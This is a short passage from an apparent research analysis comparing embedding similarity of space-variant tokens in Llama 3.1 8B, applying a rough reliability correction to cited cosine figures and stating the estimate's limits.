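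For space variants, we can apply the correction to individual tokens, using the cosine of about 0.8 between Schäfer and colleagues' interchangeable copies as a rough reliability for a single row. Dividing Hamilton and Mimno's average of 0.369 for Llama 3.1 8B by 0.8 gives 0.46, so training noise probably explains little of the gap between space variants. This is approximate because the figures come from very different models. It also doesn't show whether the variants' concept directions agree, because part of the gap is probably a shared offset, which cancels in matched pairs.
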